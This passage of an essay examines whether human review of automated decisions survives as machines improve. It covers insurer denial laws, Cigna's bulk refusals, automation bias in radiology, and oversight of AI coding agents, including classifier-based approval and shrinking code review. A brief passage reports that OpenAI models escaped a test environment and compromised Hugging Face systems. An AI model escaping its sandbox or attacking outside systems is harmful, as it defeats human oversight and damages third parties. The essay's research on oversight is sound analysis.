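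A British lender can therefore drop the person who approves each application and keep someone available for complaints, without showing that its program decides better than its staff did. The act makes this easier whether or not the program is accurate, so more automation in Britain would not be evidence that machine superiority had caused it.

### Why insurers need a clinician to say no

Some American states have begun requiring that people make certain health insurance decisions. Insurers often require approval before they will pay for a treatment, and they use software to process the requests. California lets them use AI for this, but since January 2025 only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska passed related laws in 2025.

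The requirement covers only refusals. If an insurer receives 1,000 requests and its program classifies 900 as meeting the rules, the insurer can approve those at once and send the other 100 to a clinician. This narrows the set of cases a person sees by result rather than by difficulty. German data protection law similarly lets an insurer settle a claim automatically if the customer gets what they asked for.

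Insurers already have a reason to look for wrongful approvals, which cost them money. A wrongful refusal harms the patient and saves the insurer money, at least at first. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, patients appealed only about 12% of refused requests in 2023, according to the health policy organization KFF. More than 80% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who didn't, and some may have won by sending in missing paperwork. Even so, the figures suggest that many sound requests are refused and stay refused, which is a good reason to have a clinician review a request before the insurer refuses it, and not only on appeal.

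The distinction works less well where the main danger is false reassurance. Nobody appeals a mammogram that a program has wrongly classified as normal, because the patient doesn't know about the mistake. An insurer's approval can also do harm if the treatment is unnecessary, but the doctor who requested it has at least considered the patient's case.

These laws apply however accurate the program is. A program that made half as many wrongful refusals as clinicians do would still need a clinician to approve each refusal, so better programs won't end the requirement unless legislators change it. The requirement also doesn't ensure that the clinician reads the file, as cases of doctors signing denials in bulk have shown.

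### The American Medical Association draws a line

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants human review on both sides of the insurance decision. In June 2026 its delegates adopted the principle that AI should assist doctors and not decide by itself, according to the association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*. They also opposed replacing a physician's review with AI in coverage decisions. Later that year, the AMA announced a policy that AI can't be licensed as a physician.

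The licensing policy responds to real proposals. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution, asked the AMA to draft laws against independent licenses for AI "providers". It cited Utah's waiver for prescription renewals, the Cicero Institute's model bill and a bill in Congress that could let AI prescribe drugs. The resolution was only a proposal, but it shows what worried doctors before the AMA adopted its policy.

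A state that adopted the AMA's position and refused to license AI would stop the Cicero plan, but it could still allow other AI systems to operate without a doctor's approval. The eye test IDx-DR needs no medical license because the FDA authorized it as a device, and Utah's automated renewals carry a doctor's name.

An older AMA policy, which Tyroch reprints, would restrict machines more by requiring, with few exceptions, that a qualified human be able to override an AI's output in medical decisions. A qualified human is a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. A family doctor who can't read retinal images would not qualify to oversee IDx-DR, so a clinic would need an eye specialist, which would defeat the program's purpose. But in the same policy, the AMA also expects makers of autonomous AI to carry insurance and accept liability for its mistakes, which suggests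 that it doesn't oppose every such system.

The AMA hasn't fully decided whether its objection is about evidence. Bruce reported that its October 2026 framework would have AI earn clinical authority by proving itself. But no trial could qualify a program for a license that the law reserves for people. John Whyte, who heads the AMA, has made both kinds of argument. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that he doubted patients with chest pain would want a language model to treat them, and that he also called medicine "an art".

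Whyte was answering an opinion piece that Zeke Emanuel, a former White House adviser, and others wrote in the medical journal *JAMA*. They argued that AI already matches or beats doctors at five tasks, including diagnosis and choosing treatments, and that keeping doctors involved may make results worse. They expected autonomous AI that outperforms doctors to be ready for some medical work by 2030. Whyte replied that performing a diagnostic test isn't the same as practicing medicine. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why a doctor should approve the test's result.

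### The case for a human that doesn't depend on accuracy

Supporters of a right to a human decision usually give four reasons that would still apply if the machine were proven superior. They argue that people should get an explanation for decisions that affect them, that they should be able to contest those decisions, and that someone should be answerable for mistakes. Some also think it is degrading for a machine to decide whether a person goes to prison or loses a benefit, even if it decides correctly. Wisconsin's Supreme Court relied on a related idea in *State v. Loomis* when it insisted that a sentence rest on more than a risk score.

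In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq examines arguments for such a right and concludes that none justifies a general one. Machines will sometimes be more accurate, so a right to a human could leave people with worse decisions. Human officials also often give no reasons or hearing, and the reasons they do give may not be the ones behind their decisions. Humans generalize too, since a judge who thinks young defendants deserve a second chance is applying a rule about a group, much as a formula does.

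Huq would replace the right to a human with a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people it rates at a 30% risk go on to reoffend. Huq's use of the term also covers fairness, privacy and due process. Standards of fairness can conflict, as the dispute over COMPAS showed, so someone would have to choose between them. A defendant would also have difficulty finding out whether a score meets any of them.

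Much of what supporters of human sign-off want is possible without it. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated process used their data, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. A company can accept legal responsibility for its program, as the makers of IDx-DR did. A person can hear an appeal against a machine's decision.

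Appeals help only those who use them, however, and the Medicare Advantage figures show how few people may do so. The case for having a person review decisions before they take effect is stronger where mistakes are serious and people are unlikely to complain. But that case depends partly on accuracy, because the reviewer is there to catch wrongful refusals, and a trial could show whether they do.

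The argument from dignity is different because no trial could answer it. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment wanted a human decision-maker even when the machine made fewer mistakes, so some people evidently value having one for its own sake. Huq replies that human officials often treat people badly. That reply is weaker here, because bad treatment is a reason to improve officials and doesn't prove that a machine would be just as acceptable. But the argument from dignity requires a person who pays attention to the case, and someone who signs hundreds of refusals without reading them offers little more respect than a program would.

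Huq does accept limits on machine decisions, but bases them on what prediction can do. A program needs a measurable outcome and enough past cases to learn from. It can estimate how likely a 19-year-old burglar is to reoffend, but that estimate doesn't determine how much mercy a 19-year-old deserves. Judges in Virginia departed from their risk scores partly over that question, which a more accurate score would not have answered.

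## When the signature stays, is there still a review?

In many US states, a health insurer can't refuse a claim on medical grounds until one of its doctors has reviewed it. Doctors at the insurer Cigna still signed such refusals, but ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that they were doing so without reading the patients' files. This is probably the clearest documented case of review in name only, although Cigna disputes much of the account.

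### Cigna's bulk refusals

Cigna's PxDx system checks each test or treatment against a list of the illnesses for which Cigna considers it appropriate. If the two don't match, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who can sign the refusal. Former Cigna doctors said they signed in batches, and one said signing 50 took about ten seconds. Company documents showed more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work in total. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 80 doctors working full time for those two months.

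One patient, Nick van Terheyden, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal.

Cigna used to simply pay many cheap claims because a refusal could cost up to a few hundred dollars to process, so the system did not replace careful reviews. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. An ordinary review could have cost more than that, so the saving depended on the doctor not doing one. Nobody appears to have shown that the list made better decisions than doctors, so the case doesn't support the claim that machine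 superiority erodes review.

In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its directors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before agreeing to a refusal. Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, quotes a company statement that patients had already received their care and that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm." Checking a code against a list takes little judgment. But a doctor's review is supposed to catch patients the list doesn't fit, and the evidence about them is usually in the file.

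Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let two of their three claims proceed, though not for every plaintiff. Some of Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that PxDx kept this promise, but the judge found that a plan's plain language doesn't let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button." At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' account was true. The two sides were still taking testimony in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The plaintiffs planned to ask in October to represent a wider class of patients, and written arguments on that request would run until March 2027.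 A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

### Why reviewers stop looking

A review can become a formality without a company planning it, and a more accurate machine makes this more likely. Suppose a machine is wrong in one case out of 200, and a reviewer who spends two minutes on each case catches 60% of the errors. The reviewer makes one correction every 333 cases, or about every 11 hours. If the machine improves to one error in 2,000, the reviewer makes one correction about every 111 hours. Someone who has agreed with the machine for weeks will reasonably start to feel that checking wastes time.

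People are also worse at finding things that are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six radiologists read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. A reviewer looking for a good machine's occasional mistakes has a similar problem, though these radiologists weren't checking a machine. So the 60% catch rate in the example would probably fall as the machine improved.

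A high volume of decisions makes this worse. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or the AI's known weaknesses.

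Disagreeing also usually takes more effort than agreeing. Probation officers and child-welfare screeners may need a supervisor's approval to depart from a score. At Cigna, the pressure came from managers. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a medical director who found the wrong name, body part or disease in files that nurses had prepared. In one, a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient, which would almost certainly have led to a refusal. Day said her bosses told her to work faster or risk losing her job. Those files did not come from PxDx, but they show what a doctor can catch by reading them.

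### What wrong suggestions do to experts

Reviewers normally see the machine's answer before forming their own, so they start from that answer and have to argue themselves out of it. This encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. People may follow a wrong suggestion despite contrary evidence, or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI. The first ten AI ratings were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table combines the two accuracy figures to estimate how many of those 40 images each group rated correctly.

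| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct ratings out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | About 25 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | About 26 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | About 28 |

A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have given 28 correct ratings. The very experienced radiologists therefore did only about as well as the supposed AI, which was wrong 30% of the time, and the others did worse. The radiologists never rated images without a suggestion, so the gap between the two accuracy columns includes both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

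*Automation bias in action*, a July 2026 study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, did include unaided readings. Ten readers from England's breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at those images slightly less intently.

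By contrast, on normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and only 21% without it. The AI attached a score to each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers about an area that already worried them. The study was small, and the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 images, far more often than in ordinary screening.

Even so, the result matters for programs that keep one radiologist to read low-risk mammograms. That reader's main job is to find cancers the AI has missed, the task these readers did worst at. If readers in the British EDITH trial can see that the AI has rated an image as low risk, the trial may underestimate how many cancers an independent reader would catch.

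Experience seems to protect people better against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%.

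A reviewer who spots an error can still sign off on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists sometimes classified a breast image correctly while looking at a wrong AI estimate of the patient's risk. In 19.4% of those cases, they changed their plan for the patient to fit the estimate.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), however, found that radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support, spending more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This search is efficient when the AI marks the right areas, but it makes a cancer elsewhere easier to miss. Automation bias weakens the review as a safeguard even where the machine improves the average result.

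### Losing the skill to check

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Engineers automate the routine work and leave the operator to monitor the process and take over when something goes wrong. Taking over an abnormal process requires more skill than running a normal one, but the operator now gets little practice. The first operators of an automated plant can rely on what they learned when they ran it by hand, but their successors never had that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

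A study of colonoscopies suggests that medical skills may fade in a similar way. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to highlight possible polyps. The doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of unaided ones afterwards.

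The comparison covered 1,443 unaided procedures, but patients were not randomly assigned to a period or to an examination without AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, reports that evidence is still scarce on whether such AI improves or erodes doctors' skills. If the Polish result is right, though, a few months of using AI can weaken the skills of the doctors who are supposed to notice its mistakes. A hospital that compares the AI with doctors who already depend on it could also mistake their decline for new proof that the AI is superior.

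### Rules that assume people can oversee machines

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that lawmakers have relied on human oversight as a safeguard even though it doesn't work. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. The others emphasize that officials may depart from the machine's output, or require their involvement to be meaningful. Green finds that most research contradicts the assumption behind all of these rules, that people can reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong.

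Green's second objection is that the rules make bad tools easier to adopt. An agency can answer complaints about a biased or secret formula by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. In *State v. Loomis*, for instance, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using a risk score whose formula was secret, partly because they still had discretion. Such reassurance doesn't protect the public if the official can't really correct the formula.

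Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a problem, control over their own actions and the motivation to do the job well. A law can grant the power to intervene, but the other three depend on staffing, training and workload. According to the former doctors, Cigna's medical directors could refuse to sign but lacked the information they needed to know when they should.

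Green would make the agency explain in writing, before it uses an algorithm, why the tool suits the decision. The agency would also have to provide evidence that any human oversight works and that the tool improves officials' decisions. The public would then review this justification, and the agency couldn't use the tool without approval. This would have put useful pressure on the Dutch probation services, whose officers worked with a faulty risk score for years.

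The proposal has a gap when the program is better than its reviewers. Suppose an agency proves that a program outperforms its staff and that having staff review the program doesn't improve its output. Green would not let the agency rely on the program alone in high-stakes decisions, partly because such decisions can require ethical judgment about a particular person. But if the decision is mostly a prediction, the same evidence could justify removing the reviewer rather than the program.

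A nominal reviewer can still be useful to an institution as someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone," who absorbs blame and protects the technology and its owners, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the control room indicator showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Many early accounts nevertheless blamed the operators.

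This gives institutions a reason to keep a signature that no longer improves anything, so we should expect them to keep it even after a machine proves superior. But the protection isn't complete. The patients in the California case sued Cigna, not the doctors who signed.

### Which remedies have been tested

Reviewers do catch errors in some conditions, as Allegheny County's screeners did when a fault corrupted their risk scores. The best-tested way to encourage this is to have people form a judgment before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide first, some had to click to see the AI's suggestion, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing a suggestion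 and an explanation immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so employers might find them hard to keep.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer makes people more independent but not necessarily more accurate. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded their own findings first took no longer, and they agreed less often with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Berger and colleagues got better results by having a second person settle disagreements between the human and the AI. An institution also has to collect the disagreements and look for patterns. The Dutch probation officers judged each case before checking the score, but nobody corrected the score's formula as a result.

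Airport security has long used planted test cases. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of bags and tells screeners about any they miss. In laboratory searches, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. An office that approves insurance or welfare decisions could plant false recommendations in the same way, provided it removed them before they took effect. It would need many of them to assess each reviewer. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, or 60%, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If a team catches 120 of 200, the range for the team narrows to about 53% to 67%.

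There is less direct evidence for protected time. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment shows that a pause can be part of a successful design, but not that reviewers with smaller caseloads catch more errors. Pauses would also take a lot of time at scale, since 30 seconds on each of Cigna's 300,000 refusals would have added up to 2,500 hours. Reviewing only borderline cases would free up time, and Faas and colleagues' participants liked that approach, but it would miss errors in cases the machine scores with high confidence.

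Studies of bail, probation and hiring have measured the quality of overrides but didn't test whether telling reviewers their results improves their work. The closest evidence comes from a simulated flight task, in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Cigna's monthly scorecards showed its medical directors how many PxDx claims they had cleared. To score accuracy instead, a second doctor would have to read a random sample of the files, including those of patients who never appealed.

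## Are people still approving what AI agents do?

A doctor at Cigna had one decision to sign for each claim. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task step by step, may take hundreds of actions to finish one job. A coding agent reads and edits files, runs commands and sometimes contacts other computers. An organization that wants a person to approve this work has to decide whether they will approve each action, the plan or the finished result.

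### Actions, plans and finished code

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, lets users choose how often it asks for approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a manual mode in which the agent asks permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In plan mode, it studies the code and proposes changes before making any. In auto mode, a second AI model checks actions in the user's place and blocks those that look dangerous. Another setting turns off nearly all the checks, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines.

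Developers usually submit finished code as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review and approve before it becomes part of the product. A company can therefore stop approving an agent's actions and still require approval for its code. But that review can't prevent harm the agent does while writing the code, such as deleting a database.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

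In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience, reposted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The technology news site The Decoder reported that new users let the agent run without approving anything in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% by about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does between two user messages), compared with 5% for new users.

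The two trends are compatible because someone who lets the agent run can't stop a mistake by refusing permission and has to step in instead. Many experienced users had replaced sign-off with monitoring. The study can't show how closely they were watching, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

Users were approving 97% of permission requests by the summer, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and an earlier figure in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) was 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, which could explain the high rate. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which come up less often than permission requests and concern something the user has an opinion about. Some users may have rejected a sound plan because they wanted something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how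 often the plans were wrong.

About 62% of users had at some point turned off approval checks or told the agent not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

### Testing users against the classifier

Anthropic then measured how well human reviewers caught dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it. The classifier judged the same commands.

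| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. If either could have blocked a command, together they would have caught 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

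The result is striking, but the experiment doesn't show how many harmless commands the classifier would have stopped. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The testers also had no projects of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people are at work.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. About 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so the manual sessions may have been riskier to begin with.

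On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. Anthropic later extended it to other customers and to most of its Claude apps. Anthropic had first compared the person and the machine more directly than most of the courts, hospitals and lenders that relaxed a human check. But it also had other reasons for the change, and might have made it on weaker evidence. Users were already avoiding approval requests, and business customers who used auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests.

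The new default reduces the sign-off requirement but doesn't remove it. Users can switch back to manual approval, and the agent returns to it after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An engineer who knows the system might do much better than the testers did, though the experiment gives no evidence of that.

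### More code, and less of it reviewed

Human review of finished code has also shrunk, for a different reason. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. The researchers attribute at least a 1.5-fold increase to AI but can't tell how much of the rest it caused.

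Pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The table applies the reported shares to 100 pull requests before the target and to the corresponding 310 after it.

| | Before the target | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 (89%) | About 211 (68%) |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39 (39%) | About 65 (21%) |
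| Not reviewed by any person | 11 (11%) | About 99 (32%) |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19 (19%) | About 260 (84%) |

People therefore reviewed more than before, but the amount of code that no colleague had looked at grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The automated reviewers may have been a good substitute, or many of the lost human reviews may have been a formality. He and his colleagues warn that reversals are a crude measure, since they miss bugs that nobody has found and code that will be hard to maintain. A company whose staff read less of its code may also take longer to notice which changes it should reverse.

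Reviewers had more pull requests than they could read. They didn't seem to be skipping AI-written code because they trusted it, since pull requests that the company labeled as AI-authored were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same developer in the same month. Nobody had first shown that the automated tools reviewed code better than people did. The case is good evidence that the volume of machine output can erode human review, but not that machine superiority does.

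A broader study of public code, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), found a similar pattern in AI projects from 224 organizations on GitHub, a site where developers share code. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI, but that gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30%, so these contributors already had less review than most before they used them.

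Reviewers are also looking for different things. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at one large company. Of the 322 who answered a question about the focus of their reviews, 71% said it had moved toward higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. This could be a better use of their time if automated tools catch the smaller mistakes. But developers who used AI to help with reviews reported no less difficulty keeping up.

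Organizations have adopted opposite rules on human code review. Newman and colleagues quote the software company StrongDM's instruction to its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Guidelines from the Debian operating system project and OWASP, a software security group, require human review of every pull request. Both rules apply regardless of the agent's error rate.

### Do agents make their overseers worse?

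Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising an agent gradually makes people worse at it. Users have to do their own work while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than they can read them, so they start approving out of habit. Over time they also lose the skills they need to spot mistakes, as Bainbridge predicted for the operators of automated plants.

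Mitchell and colleagues describe a danger that Bainbridge's plants didn't have. Developers can use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may produce agents that write more confident, oversimplified plans, which are harder to check properly. The paper presents this feedback loop as a possibility and doesn't measure it.

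The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers supports the claim about fatigue. Evidence that coding agents cause lasting harm is weaker, because much of what the paper cites is self-reported or comes from studies of other tools, such as essay-writing chatbots. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users suggests that some people learn when to step in.

One of the three alternative views the paper answers is that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent needs permission to act while a long plan is under way, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This explains why adapting to agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't. They may already have adapted in one way, by switching from approving every command to reading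 plans.

Others think better explanations and records of the agent's work would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and suggest showing related changes together so that the user can judge them as a whole. But because a better record won't help someone too tired to read it, they also want employers to provide breaks, move people between tasks and assign approval to someone who doesn't benefit from it. People who approve their own coding agent's actions don't meet that last condition, because they want the job finished.

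Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the view that oversight will become unnecessary once developers can reliably train AI to do what people want. They argue that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that safety rules require oversight now. They also doubt that training on people's ratings would achieve this, because people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when those answers make them less critical.

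None of these replies fully deals with Anthropic's experiment, which suggests that a second machine could do much of the checking better than a tired person. Mitchell and colleagues would let automated checks supplement human review where no judgment is needed. So the disagreement is about how much of the work needs judgment. Recognizing a command that would wipe a disk probably doesn't, but deciding whether a new feature is worth building does. Users' willingness to reject plans is consistent with that distinction.

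### New approvals for more capable models

Greater capability has also led companies to add approvals. In its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI set thresholds for dangerous abilities. It won't release a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal group recommends which safeguards are needed, and the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation.

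Astra became the first model to reach the Critical threshold, which it did in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, explains that with the right tools the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, had already linked the pace of development to stronger safeguards. It followed an incident in which OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

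Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar," according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, so its review was more than a formality. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* then argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) on the most advanced models. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before public release. Utah's prescription pilots, by contrast, reduce doctors' review at each stage.

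These reviewers approve a model, which may then take millions of actions that nobody approves. AI companies can therefore add release reviews while dropping permission requests. OpenAI added its reviews because the models could do more damage, which they could do without making better decisions than people. The reviews show that more capable AI doesn't always get less human approval, but they don't show whether people would still require approval if the AI were proven to make better decisions than the person giving it.

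The US government has also become involved in the release of advanced models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release, and expressly created no license requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, which would mean that companies need government approval for their most capable models even though no law formally requires it.

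### Two forecasts

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) expect competition to push people out of decisions. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. A company that keeps people in its decisions will be slower and more expensive than rivals that don't, and governments will face similar pressure from other countries. People could eventually lose the ability to change course, even if each replacement looks sensible and no AI seizes power.

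Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organizations and laws change slowly. They think adoption will be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They expect people to stay in control and to spend more of their work deciding what AI should do and supervising it. People could keep control without approving every action, for example by using automated monitoring, limiting what the AI can access and having ways to shut it down.

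The company that He and colleagues studied fits the first forecast better. Almost a third of its pull requests went without human review because its managers had set a target for output, not because of any finding about the quality of reviews. The managers could still restore the reviews, so they hadn't lost control in the sense that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

The speed of the change is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The share of that company's pull requests labeled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90% within the 28-month study. But developers can undo many mistakes in code, so fast adoption there is weak evidence about hospitals or aircraft. Anthropic's February study also found that users gave agents less freedom than the agents could handle, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

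*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the idea that serious consequences for errors slow the move away from human approval. Interviews with 18 senior practitioners showed that how much authority organizations gave AI, and how people oversaw it, varied by field and did not follow a single path toward autonomy. One participant designs driver-assistance systems that should fail no more than once in 100 million hours. The sample is too small to show how common any arrangement is.

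Auto mode fits either forecast. Kulveit and colleagues could count it as more decisions made without a person, while Narayanan and Kapoor could see it as a better form of control. OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence for lasting human control, because the company gave up a product. Human control would face a harder test if a competitor released a similar model before OpenAI's reviewers made their decision.
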